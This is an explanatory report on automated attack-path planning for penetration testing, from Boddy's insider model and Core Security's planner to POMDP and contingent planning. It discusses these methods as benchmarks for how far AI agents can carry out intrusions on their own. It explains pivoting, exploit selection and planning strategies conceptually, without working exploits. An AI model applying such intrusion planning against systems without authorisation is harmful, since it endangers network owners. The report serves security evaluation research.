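# Automated attack-path planning as a yardstick for the autonomous cyber-offense capability of AI models

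## What is attack-path planning, and what would it be used to measure?

Attack-path planning is the automated search for a sequence of steps that would take an attacker from a starting position in a computer network to a goal, such as control of a particular server. It combines security testing, in which people break into systems with the owner's permission, with automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that since the early 1970s has studied how to find actions that reach a stated goal. Researchers first combined the two in 2005 to help defenders see their own weak points. The same methods might also provide a fixed yardstick for how far an AI model can carry out an intrusion on its own.

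### Breaking in with permission

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual steps. Testers agree rules and goals with management, scan the network, compare what they find with databases of known flaws, and then attack, keeping a record as they go. The attack confirms flaws that the scan could only suggest. For this, testers need an exploit, which is a piece of code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access or control.

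Testers alternate between scanning and attacking, because an exploit often gives them less than full control but shows them more of the network. Suppose a company's document server accepts connections only from machines inside the office. A tester on the internet cannot reach it directly, but may be able to take over an office computer that is exposed to the internet and attack the server from there. The access an attacker has at a given moment is called a foothold, and using one compromised machine to attack the next is called pivoting. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes real intruders pivoting through several systems and accounts before they reach their target. The whole sequence from starting position to goal is called an attack path. A flaw that looks minor on its own can matter a great deal because of its place on such a path.

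An attack graph shows many attack paths in one diagram. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed a graph in which each node is a state of the attack (which machines the attacker has reached, and with what privileges) and each edge is a single action leading from one state to another. Edges are weighted by the attacker's effort or chance of success, so a short path represents an attack that takes little effort or is likely to succeed. Software would build the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. Security teams had been drawing enormous attack graphs by hand, which Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, called tedious, error-prone and impractical for large systems. They define an attack graph as containing every path that ends in the intruder's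 success, whereas a planner only has to return one.

### The planning problem

Classical planning is the automated search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It assumes that the planner has a complete description of the starting state and that each action has one certain outcome. A planning problem is described with facts, such as "the attacker controls machine A", each of which is true or false at any moment. The starting state lists the facts that are true at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action in the planner's action set has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

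A state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a has preconditions pre(a), a set add(a) of facts it adds, a set del(a) of facts it deletes, and a cost c(a). The planner can apply a if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is then (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from the starting state to a state containing every goal fact, and its cost is c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). The planner returns such a plan or determines that none exists.

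Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. PDDL separates the domain (the kinds of fact and the possible actions) from the problem (a particular starting state and goal), so researchers can compare many networks by changing only the problem. *CVE2AP* (2026), which proposes generating attack models with language models, describes PDDL as widely adopted for modeling multi-step attacks and says that most existing approaches still assume a person writes the model by hand.

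A small example needs no real software. Take four machines called Start, A, B and Goal. The attacker controls Start and wants Goal, and the action set has four members:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | attacker controls Start | attacker controls A | 10 |
| A to Goal | attacker controls A | attacker controls Goal | 10 |
| Start to B | attacker controls Start | attacker controls B | 5 |
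| B to Goal | attacker controls B | attacker controls Goal | 30 |

The route through A totals 10 + 10 = 20, and the route through B totals 5 + 30 = 35. An attacker who always took the next step with the lowest number would move to B and end up with a total of 35. A planner that searches for the plan with the lowest total explores both routes. It reaches B at 5 and A at 10, finds that B leads to Goal at 35, then finds that A leads there at 20, and returns the plan through A. If a defender repairs the flaw behind the step from A to Goal, that action disappears and the planner returns the plan through B. If the step from B to Goal is also removed, the planner returns "no plan".

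Some real attack models are hardly more complicated than this. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) analysed the model behind a commercial attack-planning tool. In that model, each action takes the attacker from one machine to another, and the attacker never loses a machine once taken. Hoffmann showed that when there is a single target machine, the optimal plan is the shortest path through a graph, which is the kind of problem that route-finding software solves for drivers. A general planning language becomes more useful when there are several targets, or when one action can undo the effect of another.

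Planners also differ in what they guarantee. Course notes from Oregon State University call a planner sound if every sequence it returns is a true solution, complete if it answers every problem with either a plan or "no solution", and optimal if it always returns the shortest solution. When actions have costs, an optimal planner returns the solution with the lowest total cost. A planner could be sound and complete and still return the 35-unit plan in the example. This hardly matters to a defender looking for holes, but it matters when the planner is used as a yardstick, because reporting that an agent's path cost 1.75 times as much as the planner's (35 divided by 20) is informative only if the planner's path was the lowest-cost one available.

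### An insider and a secret document

In 2005, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues published the first full case, *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, which modelled a malicious insider's options against a web-based document system. Hoffmann credits them with introducing this kind of security problem to AI planning. The insider, Bob, has a legitimate account and a desk in the building, and wants to read a secret document. His colleague Greg is trusting and careless about security, and Adam administers the system.

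The model has four host computers, a firewall between two parts of the network, 56 actions and 124 predicates. A predicate is a template for facts, such as "person X is in room Y", which becomes a fact when X is replaced with Bob and Y with an office. A typical problem used 200 to 300 facts. Boddy and colleagues included many that were unrelated to software, covering rooms, doors, locks and keys, who knows which password, and who trusts whose instructions. The goal could also include a number, so the planner would look for a way to read the document while keeping a running total called detection risk low.

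Boddy and colleagues repeatedly ran the planner and changed a line or two of the model to rule out the attack it returned. In the first plan, Bob monitors traffic on the shared office network until Adam logs in as administrator, learns the password, and uses it to give himself permission to read the document. They changed the firewall to block administration traffic. In the second plan, Bob walks into Greg's office and reads the document over Greg's shoulder. They took away Bob's access to the office, and in the third plan Bob breaks into Greg's computer and forwards the contents of the screen. After seven attacks, no plan remained for Bob alone. When they added Adam to the list of malicious insiders, the planner found two more attacks that required his collaboration.

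The table lists all nine from the shortest plan to the longest, not in the order of discovery, under the names that Boddy and colleagues gave them. (Sniffing is reading traffic as it passes on a network, a spoofed message has a forged origin, a trojan is a harmful program in harmless disguise, and an ACL, or access control list, sets out who may open a document.)

| Attack | Steps in the plan | Planning time in seconds |
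|---|---|---|
| Shoulder surfing | 18 | 0.69 |
| Administrator ACL change | 23 | 1.20 |
| Direct client hack | 25 | 0.67 |
| Sniff administrator password | 28 | 1.62 |
| Misdirected email | 32 | 0.67 |
| Spoofed instructions | 36 | 0.79 |
| Spoofed email trojan | 37 | 0.73 |
| Email trojan | 37 | 0.71 |
| Sniff password from email | 44 | 4.77 |

The planner's speed is the most solid result here. The planner, Hoffmann's Metric-FF, first tries a fast search that follows one promising line, and runs a slower, complete search only if that fails. It needed the slower search for the slowest attack in the table. Boddy and colleagues contrast these times with the two hours that an earlier method needed to build an attack graph for a two-server network and an attacker with eight exploits. But they did not compare the methods directly, and the tasks differ, since the earlier method built a graph of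 many attacks and the planner returned one at a time.

The step counts are harder to interpret. In the first six lines of the printed version of the password attack, Adam sits down, logs in and opens a web browser. The planner chooses Adam's moves as well as Bob's, whereas a real Bob would have to wait for Adam to turn up. Boddy and colleagues also split large actions into as many as six smaller ones, only to save memory. Metric-FF writes out every way of filling in an action before it searches, so an action with nine blanks and three candidates for each has 3⁹ = 19,683 versions. They split one such action into two, with five and six blanks, which on the same assumption gives 3⁵ + 3⁶ = 972 versions. This makes the plan one step longer without changing the attack. So the 44-step attack isn't necessarily harder than the 18-step one, and step counts from two different models are barely comparable.

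Experts who reviewed the model thought its level of detail was right but its size too small. They informally estimated that it would have to be about ten times larger, with plans at least twice as long, to count as a real-world case. Boddy and colleagues thought this was feasible but had not done it. In their scaling test, a problem with 83 objects took 0.64 seconds. A problem with 231 objects produced nearly 200,000 filled-in actions and took 157 seconds, because the test machine ran out of memory and had to use its disk.

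The nine attacks were derived from a PDDL model, and nobody carried them out. Bob, Greg, Adam and their network existed only in that model. In *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning*, a companion paper by the same team, Harp, Gohde and colleagues note that when an exhaustive search returns no plan, this proves only that no method in the model reaches the goal. Hoffmann warns defenders not to treat such a result as proof of safety, because nobody can keep an exact model of a large and changing network. A model can also include attacks that are not possible in reality. Harp and colleagues suggest adding an invented action, such as the takeover of a program with no known flaw, to see what an attacker could do if such a flaw were found. The planner would then return a valid plan that nobody could yet carry out.

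### Finding a path and carrying it out

The insider model became a yardstick of sorts for planning programs. According to Hoffmann, it led to a security domain in the 2008 International Planning Competition, where these programs compete on shared problems. The competition compared how well they found paths. Testing whether a path works requires running its steps against a target, which is called executed validation.

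Attack paths predicted from scan data can differ greatly from what attackers achieve in practice. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) gave a tool called MulVAL the layout and scan results of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines in total, and had two teams of security specialists attack the same machines for two days. MulVAL marked 80 machines as open to full control by attackers, and the teams took 6 of them. It marked the other 119 as out of reach, and the teams took 34 of those. The 74 marked machines that the teams failed to take are weak evidence against the tool, since failing within two days doesn't show that no path existed. The 34 are much stronger evidence, and in every case the teams used a flaw that the scanner had failed to report. MulVAL builds attack graphs and is not a classical planner, but a planner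 working from the same scan would have the same gaps in its starting state.

Carrying out a path also takes work beyond finding it. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides an automated testing system into three parts: a planner that picks the next action, an executor that turns it into working commands and runs them, and a perceptor that turns the raw output of tools into facts the planner can use. Boddy and colleagues had built only the planner; people had written the facts for it, and there was nothing to execute.

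This matters for measuring how far an AI agent can carry an intrusion unaided. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and acts over many steps without a person choosing each one. In the four-machine example, an evaluator could test the agent in three ways. The first is to give it the whole table of actions and ask for the lowest-cost path. The right answer is the path through A, at a cost of 20, and an agent that gives it has shown that it can find a path, but not that it could get into A. The second is to give the agent the finished plan and see whether it reaches Goal, which tests only execution. The third is to place it at Start with neither table nor plan, so that it has to discover that A and B exist, choose between them, get in, recognise when a step has failed and try something else. An agent that does well on the first two tests may still do badly on the third, because misreading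 an error message during execution can spoil the next round of planning.

Human help makes such results harder to interpret. With PentestGPT, one of the language-model systems that Wang and colleagues review, human operators carried out the commands the model proposed, so any score reflects the work of both. Wang and colleagues point out that the amount of human involvement is difficult to standardise, which makes assessments inconsistent across studies. If an operator steers an agent away from the worse route through B without noting it, the record shows only that the agent reached Goal with a total of 20.

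A planner is an attractive reference because, given the same program, settings, action set, starting state and goal, it should return the same plan next year as it does today, which a panel of human testers can't guarantee. To serve as a reference for whole intrusions and not just path-finding, it would also have to run the attacks it generates, as a system from 2010 did against test networks. But a classical planner receives a complete description of the network, with every outcome certain, which is why Wang and colleagues consider traditional classical planning unsuitable for penetration testing. An agent that starts with only a foothold has a harder task, so a gap between its results and the planner's could come from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

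## What happened when a planner's attacks were actually run?

In 2010, researchers at Core Security, a company that sold penetration testing software, connected a classical planner to the company's testing tool. The planner worked out an attack path and the tool carried it out. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013; first presented at a 2010 workshop) describes the system and reports that it executed plans on a test bench. The paper gives detailed figures for the planner's speed, but not the number of executed plans that reached their goal.

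### From the testing tool to the planner and back

The tool, Core Impact, is a penetration testing framework that holds a library of exploits and can launch them at other machines. If an attack works, the framework installs a small program on the target that lets the tester give commands and attack further machines. As such libraries grew, picking the right exploit for each machine became harder, so Lucangeli Obes and colleagues wanted software to make that choice.

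The system first translates the framework's contents into PDDL. Each exploit becomes one or more actions. The preconditions are that the attacker already controls the machine where the attack starts, that the target has a particular operating system version and type of processor, that the vulnerable program is running, and that the two machines can communicate in the way the exploit needs. The effect is control of the target. The framework's record of the network's machines, operating systems and running services becomes the starting state. The goal is usually control of one particular machine.

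The planner also takes into account how long each exploit takes to run. Core Security's test suite had already recorded running times for many of its exploits, and the researchers used the averages. They set the planner to minimize the attack's total running time. The plan then goes back to the framework, which runs the steps against the target network.

One plan in the paper has 19 steps, but only five are exploits. The others establish that two machines can communicate, or record that the attacker now controls a machine. The five exploits take the attacker through four intermediate machines to the target.

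### How large a network the planner could handle

In March 2010 the framework had about 700 exploits. The planning model included only the remote exploits, which attack a machine over the network. There were almost 300 of these, but they became about 1,800 actions, an average of six per exploit, because the model had a separate version of each exploit for each operating system it worked on.

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues tried two planners. One was Metric-FF, which Boddy and colleagues had used for their insider model. The other was SGPlan, which divides a problem into parts and solves each part with a modified version of Metric-FF. They made the problems harder in four ways:

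| What they increased | Case reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the network | 480 machines | SGPlan returned a plan in 25 seconds, using less than 4 GB of memory |
| Pivoting steps | 20 pivoting steps | The plan had more than 60 steps, and memory use did not grow with depth |
| Available actions | From 720 to 1,440 | Planning time rose by 163% with Metric-FF and 124% with SGPlan |
| Machines the attacker had to take | 100 machines in a network of 200 | Metric-FF returned a plan in under 6 seconds, using slightly more than 1 GB |

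This was a large advance. A 2005 survey by Lippmann and Ingols had found that most attack-graph programs could only handle networks of fewer than 20 machines. A planner can handle larger networks because it doesn't have to build the whole graph.

Memory was the main limit. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013), a doctoral thesis that retells and extends this work, reports that the planners ran out of memory at 500 machines on a computer with 8 GB. The researchers had to repair Metric-FF before it could handle even medium-sized networks. The planner was reserving space for every possible way of filling in each predicate, including nonsensical ones with a port number in place of a machine. The model had around 300 names of machines, ports, software versions and so on, so a predicate with three blanks had 300³ = 27 million versions. When the researchers restricted each blank to names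 of the right type, the memory needed for reserving this space fell from over 4 GB to a little over 2 MB.

The two planners returned the same plans, except for the order of some actions. This is weak evidence that the plans were good, since SGPlan uses Metric-FF internally. Neither result shows that the plans had the lowest possible cost. Sarraute gives a small example in which Metric-FF missed the cheapest plan. To open a safe, the planner chose to find a written copy of the combination for $75,000 and then use it. Bribing someone who knows the combination would have cost $20,000, but that plan has three steps. Metric-FF had calculated that two steps were enough, and it compared only plans of that length. If an evaluator took $75,000 as the lowest possible cost, an AI agent that found the bribe would appear to do almost four times better than the optimum.

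### What the experiments left out

All the results in the table concern planning time or memory. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues thought these were more interesting to measure, because they considered a valid plan "a satisfactory result in itself". They report in their conclusion that connecting the planner to the framework allowed them to execute and validate plans against a test bench of scenarios. They don't say how many plans they ran, how many failed and at which step, or what the framework did after a failure. The paper therefore supports the claim that the whole process could work, but it doesn't show how often it did.

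Much of the work was also done before the planner started. The framework had already gathered information about the network, and the translation program received extra information about which machines could connect to each other. A human tester normally has to infer these connections from each machine they compromise.

The researchers say they tested both real and simulated networks, but they ran the large-scale tests only in a simulator. The main simulated network consisted of five smaller networks joined to a central one, where the attacker started. It had only four types of machine (desktops and servers, running either Windows or Linux), and the servers differed slightly because each had one randomly chosen port closed.

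### Success by random draw

Sarraute explains that the team needed to execute attack paths across hundreds of machines and, with their equipment, could only do so in simulation. Their simulator, Insight, could imitate 1,000 machines on one desktop computer. It saved effort by producing only what an attacker would ask to see. When the framework attacked a simulated machine, it sent a label identifying the exploit instead of the exploit code itself. Insight looked up the label in a database, compared the exploit's requirements with the machine's configuration, and drew a random number to decide whether the attack had worked.

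In one of Sarraute's examples, an exploit has an 83% chance of success against a certain version of Windows. If it fails, Insight makes a second random draw, with a 5% chance that the target crashes. Out of 100 attempts, about 83 would succeed, slightly fewer than one would crash the machine (17% × 5% = 0.85%), and the remaining 16 would have no visible effect.

Running a plan in Insight can show that the parts of the system work together, for example that the framework can attack a second machine from the first. But the plan's success rate depends on the probabilities entered in the database. If a real exploit would fail for a reason nobody had recorded, the simulated one would still succeed at its usual rate.

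Tests on machines with real software can expose wrong assumptions about what an exploit does. When Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL, they added by hand the flaws that the scanner had missed, but this corrected only 7 of the tool's 34 wrong predictions of safety. MulVAL modeled every exploit launched over the network as giving the attacker limited access, when these exploits actually gave full control. A planner whose actions had the same wrong effects would make the same mistake, and so would a simulator built from those actions.

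The probabilities in Insight had some basis in real tests. Core Security's testing system could run over 500 exploitation tests a day on more than 160 operating-system configurations, and the team adapted it to collect statistics for the simulator. Sarraute also describes a laboratory with more than 748 virtual machines (complete computers imitated in software, on which real programs can run), where the company ran all of Core Impact's exploits every night. The company therefore had unusually good data on how often single exploits worked, but the published work has no comparable figures for whole attack paths.

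### Why a valid plan can fail

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues note that a plan reaches its goal only "if all the actions are successful", and that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail. Sarraute gives the usual way to estimate a path's chance of success. If every step is necessary and the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the whole path succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

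Suppose each exploit in an attack path works 90% of the time. A path with five exploits would then succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A path with 20 pivoting steps, the deepest in the planning tests, needs at least 21 exploits if each one gains one machine, and would succeed about 11% of the time. At that rate, a planner could return a correct path in seconds that would usually fail when run. The 90% figure is invented for illustration, not measured on the Core Security system.

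The 59% figure assumes that the exploit succeeds or fails independently on each of the five machines. If the machines are identical, and there is a 90% chance that the exploit works on machines of this kind, then it works on all five or on none, and the path succeeds 90% of the time. An evaluator can't tell from a table of success rates for single exploits whether a path's success rate is closer to 59% or to 90%, and has to run whole paths to find out.

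If each attempt at an exploit succeeds or fails independently, as in Insight, a second try raises the chance of success at each step from 90% to 99%, and for the whole path from about 59% to 95%. Hoffmann argues that real exploits seldom behave this way, because whether one works depends mainly on how the target is set up. An exploit that has failed once will then usually fail again on the same machine, so allowing a second try leaves the chance for the whole path at about 59%.

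An attacker can also respond to failure by trying something else. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) points out that the best adaptive strategy is at least as likely to succeed as the best fixed path. In the four-machine example, suppose each of the four steps independently works 90% of the time. The route through A then succeeds 81% of the time. An attacker who switches to the route through B whenever the first route fails reaches Goal about 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²). An AI agent that changes its route could therefore succeed more often than a planner's fixed plan, even if it were no better at any single step.

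A failed attempt can make the next one harder, because some exploits crash the target when they fail, which closes every route through that machine. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues criticise an earlier attack-graph system because it could not represent such crashes. PDDL can represent the loss of a machine, but the exploit actions shown in their paper always succeed, so the planner will not favour a reliable exploit over a risky one unless someone includes reliability in the action costs.

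According to Sarraute, Core Security's product Core Insight Enterprise still considered running time but not success probability in July 2011. Suppose two exploits could compromise the same machine. Exploit X runs for 10 seconds and works 20% of the time, while exploit Y runs for 20 seconds and works 80% of the time. A planner that considers only running time chooses X. Sarraute proves that if the exploits are independent, the attacker minimises expected time by starting with the one that has the lowest ratio of running time to success probability. The ratio is 10/0.2 = 50 for X and 20/0.8 = 25 for Y. Starting with Y takes 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 seconds on average, and starting with X takes 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 seconds.

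Hoffmann, writing about Core Impact in 2015, describes a different arrangement, in which each exploit's "time" was a single number that combined its running time with its past success rate. This makes the planner more likely to choose reliable exploits, but a plan's total "time" is then neither a time nor a probability. Comparing an AI agent's path with such a plan would require knowing exactly how Core Security had combined running time and success rate.

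### Finding attacks and measuring execution

Core Security's customers may not have needed a success rate. Hoffmann had advised the company, and its product used a variant of his planner. He thought the main practical value of the product's attack planning was in finding relevant attacks, "as opposed to actually executing them". It directed security staff to the most critical problems in networks too large to check by hand. A path that works 59% of the time is a useful warning, and staff would probably want to fix it whether or not the tool had carried it out. But an evaluator who needs a yardstick for whole intrusions has to know how often the reference system reaches the goal.

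Newer work can also be unclear about what kind of success a figure measures. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) describes APEX, a system that combines planning with a search method based on random trials. In one test, APEX discovered valid attack chains on all five practice machines, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate. In a separate efficiency test, the paper reports success rates of 93% for APEX and 57% for an optimal planner on its own. These last two figures appear to count planning problems solved, so an evaluator would be wrong to read them as rates of successful intrusion.

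Holm and Helgeson (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, measured execution directly. They work at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which has its own cyber range, an isolated network for practising and testing attacks. They gave four automated attack tools a foothold in a network of 56 machines and let each one work for six hours without human help. They restored all the machines to the same state before every run. Over 283 runs with four kinds of starting access, they counted how many of the other 55 machines each tool compromised.

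The table compares these results with each tool's breadth, measured as the share of techniques in MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour that the tool at least partly supports.

| Tool | Techniques supported | Machines compromised on average, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Lore | 49% | 53 (97%) |
| Caldera | 54% | 4 (7%) |
| Infection Monkey | 10% | 0 |
| Deep Exploit | 6% | 0 |

Caldera supported slightly more techniques than Lore but compromised far fewer machines. It succeeded only when it started with administrator access to the Windows workstations, and it could not use the passwords it collected to move to other machines in the ways this network required. Deep Exploit launched about 2,000 exploits, and all of them failed, even though some machines on the network were vulnerable to known exploits. The number of attacks in a tool's library was therefore a poor guide to what it could carry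 out, which is a reason for caution about the 1,800 actions in the Core Security model.

The comparison probably favors Lore. Holm and Helgeson's agency developed it, and they acknowledge that the test network resembled networks Lore had encountered before. They also used Caldera largely as supplied, although its users normally have to adapt it to get good results. None of the four tools calculates a complete attack path in advance, as the 2010 system did. They choose their actions with rules, in two cases combined with machine learning, so their results can't substitute for Core Security's missing success rate.

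The experiment shows that such a rate can be measured, but that doing so takes many runs. Lore's total had a standard deviation of about one machine across all its runs and starting positions. Caldera's total averaged four machines with a standard deviation of seven, so a single run could have made Caldera look either useless or fairly capable.

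## What does a planner know that an intruder has to find out?

The planner that Core Security used in 2010 started with a complete description of the network: which machines existed, what software each one ran, and which of them could communicate. An intruder has to discover all of this during the attack. In 2015, Hoffmann described each of the simplifications behind such planning models, so readers can see how much of an intruder's work a planner skips.

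### Eight assumptions

The first five assumptions in the table describe the 2010 model. The next two apply to models in which the attacker is uncertain about something, and Hoffmann added the last one for models that give each exploit a probability of success.

| Assumption | Meaning | Hoffmann's view |
|---|---|---|
| Known network | The attacker knows which machines exist and which can communicate | Unrealistic for an outside attacker |
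| Known configurations | The attacker knows what software every machine runs | Unrealistic for an outside attacker, and even for Core Security's own tool |
| Static network | The attacker's actions never change a machine's software or connections | Benign |
| Gains never lost | The attacker keeps every machine, password or access right once gained | Sensible, and common in security models |
| Each action is a hop | Every action starts from a controlled machine and gains control of another | A special case worth studying |
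| Success or nothing | An exploit either works or has no effect | A simplification, since some failed exploits crash the target |
| Fixed outcomes | An exploit or scan always has the same result on the same configuration | Benign |
| One try | The attacker may use each exploit only once on each machine | Follows from a static network and fixed outcomes |

Hoffmann calls an assumption benign when breaking it would rarely matter in practice. One such assumption is that the network is static. Real attackers sometimes change a setting on a machine so that another exploit will work, but he considers such attacks less frequent, and a modeller can represent them by listing the same machine several times, once for each configuration. Another benign assumption is that an exploit's outcome is fixed. Some exploits depend on which programs are running at that moment, but he thinks this is uncommon. An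 intruder can also lose everything at once if defenders notice the attack, which Hoffmann treats as the end of the attack, outside the model.

The one-try rule stops a model from treating repeated attempts as new random draws. Without the rule, ten attempts with an exploit that works on 30% of similar machines would succeed in the model about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even if the exploit can never work on the target machine.

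Both assumptions that Hoffmann calls unrealistic are about knowledge. Core Security's tool had a reliable map of the connections, but individual users maintained their own machines, so nobody could keep track of every configuration. The tool therefore scanned the network first and gave the planner the most plausible configuration for each machine. Hoffmann notes that he chose "plausible" deliberately, because the selection wasn't based on a probabilistic model. If the guess was wrong about a machine on the attack path, the plan could fail there, and it contained no alternative.

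### Why the search is easy

Under these assumptions, planning an attack on a single target becomes a route-finding problem. An exploit in the 2010 model requires control of the machine it is launched from, and its other preconditions concern the network's connections and the target's configuration. In a known and static network, those other preconditions don't change during the attack, so a program can check them in advance for every pair of machines and discard the exploits that don't apply. Each remaining exploit requires only control of one machine, and its only effect is control of another.

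In the four-machine example, suppose that three exploits might lead from Start to A. One needs an operating system that A doesn't run, so the program discards it. The other two would work, at costs of 10 and 25, but only the one with the lower cost can be part of a lowest-cost plan. Doing the same for the other pairs leaves Start to A at 10, A to Goal at 10, Start to B at 5 and B to Goal at 30. The attacker never loses control of a machine and needs only one to launch the next exploit, so if costs are treated as distances, the lowest-cost plan is the shortest route from Start to Goal, which runs through A and costs 20.

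In a 2015 talk, Hoffmann described Core Security's attack planning as roughly equivalent to running Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph of the network. The algorithm, published in 1959, is an efficient method for finding shortest routes.

Planning is harder when the attacker wants several machines, because one step can serve more than one goal. Suppose the step from B to Goal had a weight of 18 instead of 30. The route to Goal with the lowest total weight would still run through A (20, against 23 through B). But an attacker who wanted both B and Goal would do better to go through B, which gains both for a total of 23, than to take the best route to each separately, for a total of 20 + 5 = 25. Hoffmann notes that the problem is manageable for a fixed number of targets. If the number of targets can grow, it becomes the Steiner tree problem (finding the set of links with the lowest total weight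 that joins a given set of points), which is much harder.

Core Security had practical reasons to use a general planner anyway. Using an existing program was quicker and cheaper than writing a new one. The program could also be adapted to suggest several attacks instead of one, and it allowed for more detailed models.

A program that solves the single-target problem shows very little skill at intrusion. The hard part is finding out which machines, connections and working exploits exist. Once someone has written these down, a textbook algorithm can find the attack path.

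In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2018) modelled the networks of two real organisations using a commercial scanner. A scan from one position would have missed machines behind firewalls, so they ran the scanner from a machine inside every subnetwork (a group of machines that can reach one another directly) and once more from outside. An intruder starting outside would need a foothold in each subnetwork to collect the same information, and gaining those footholds is a large part of the intrusion. The scans listed only possible flaws. Finding out which ones were real would have meant attacking the machines, which the researchers did not do.

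Missing information can raise the cost of an attack even if the intruder makes no obvious mistake. Suppose an intruder at Start can see A and B but nothing beyond them. Taking B first is reasonable because it costs only 5. From B, the intruder sees that reaching Goal would cost another 30, so it takes A for 10, hoping to find a lower-cost route. It then reaches Goal from A for 10. The total is 25, compared with the planner's 20.

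### Describing ignorance with probabilities

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) represents the intruder's ignorance by replacing the known configurations with probabilities. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decisions in which the true state is hidden. The attacker has a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the network, and updates it after each scan or exploit. Solving the model produces a policy, a rule that gives the next action for any belief. The best policy has the highest expected reward after subtracting penalties for the actions.

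Their worked example has one target machine and two exploits, each aimed at a different program. Both exploits fail if a certain memory protection is on, and the attacker cannot directly observe whether it is. The protection was off when last tested 30 days ago, but it is now more than 70% likely to be on. The attacker gains 100 points for taking control of the machine and loses 10 for each action.

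After a scan shows that the first program is probably present, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it is worth 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 on average. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protection is more likely to be on, and the second exploit's chance of working falls to about 5%. Trying it would then be worth 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5 on average, so the best policy is to leave this machine alone. A classical plan cannot include this reasoning, because each of its actions has one certain outcome and there are no failures to learn from.

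The policy also scans more selectively. Core Security's tool had to run all its scans before planning, which took time and produced a lot of network traffic. In the POMDP, a scan is an action with a penalty, and the attacker scans only when the result might change what it does next.

The drawback is that the model grows quickly with the number of machines. The machine in the example can be in 19 different conditions, including the one in which the attacker controls it. Five such machines have 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, combinations of conditions, and ten have about 6 trillion. The 2012 paper includes solutions for up to six machines with a few exploits, so Hoffmann slightly overstated the problem when he later wrote that models with more than one machine were infeasible, but the limit was certainly low. When Shmaryahu and colleagues tried a POMDP solver on small samples from their real networks,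 it took 3,349 seconds on one problem with three machines and produced no result for a slightly larger one, also with three machines.

Sarraute and colleagues dealt with this by solving POMDPs only for single machines and combining the results. Their program divides the network into groups of subnetworks, compares the routes through each group, and chooses which machine to attack first in each subnetwork. The reward for taking a machine includes the value of whatever can be reached through it. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, the program finished in under 37 seconds.

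The shortcut appears to reduce quality only slightly, but the researchers could measure this only on networks of up to six machines. The combined policies scored about 2% lower on average than policies for the whole network, and 14% lower in the worst case. The average loss grew with the number of machines, reaching 4.4% at six, and the loss at 100 machines is unknown.

Even this model accounts for only part of what an intruder doesn't know. Sarraute and colleagues still assumed that the attacker knew the network's structure and every firewall's rules. They also assumed a perfect record of every machine from the previous test, 50 days earlier in their experiments, and calculated which updates users had probably installed since then. These assumptions suit a tool for regular testing by a security team, which has slightly outdated records, but an outside intruder has no such records.

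### Preparing for a list of possibilities

Shmaryahu and colleagues proposed a compromise called contingent planning, in which the attacker has a list of possibilities but no probabilities for them. For example, a machine might run one of three operating systems, and the plan covers each one. The plan is a tree that branches wherever the attacker observes something. In the four-machine example, the attacker could first try to take A, then try to reach Goal from A, and turn to B if either attempt fails. A branch may end without reaching the goal only if the planner can show that no possible route remains.

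This approach can handle much larger networks. The contingent planner took 116 seconds for a network of 35 machines and 3,270 seconds for one of 95. A POMDP for the smaller network would have about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states. On the three-machine problem, the contingent planner took 0.19 seconds, compared with 3,349 seconds for the POMDP solver. On the tiny networks where a comparison was possible, the contingent plans collected between 7% and 20% less reward than the POMDP policies. The researchers considered the rewards the weakest part of their POMDP model because they had chosen the values themselves.

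The planning times for the real networks may be misleadingly short. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, an earlier workshop paper by Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, reports the same 116 seconds for a network of about 35 machines. In that test, the researchers added false possibilities for the attacker to consider, such as a second operating system for each machine. The planner could include a step to check for the false system, but it used the true configuration, which the attacker was not supposed to know, to skip the branches where the check came back positive. The 116 seconds therefore don't include planning for everything the attacker thought possible.

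The contingent planner also received the network's structure in advance. Shmaryahu and colleagues say this assumption would be easy to drop by adding actions that reveal a machine's neighbours, but that an attacker who knows nothing about the structure "is forced to blindly tread into the network", which makes it difficult to plan a clever attack.

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, found that most research on training attackers by trial and error (reinforcement learning) let the attacker see the whole network, even though the simulators could hide parts of it. They built a simulator that hides information and creates a new network of, for example, five to eight machines for each attempt, so that the attacker cannot memorise one layout. Attackers that received a summary of their past observations learned up to four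 times faster than those trained with other methods. But the simulator has a maximum number of machines and chooses their software from fixed lists, so although the attacker doesn't know what is on each machine, the model already includes everything that could be there.

### Discoveries that nobody can list in advance

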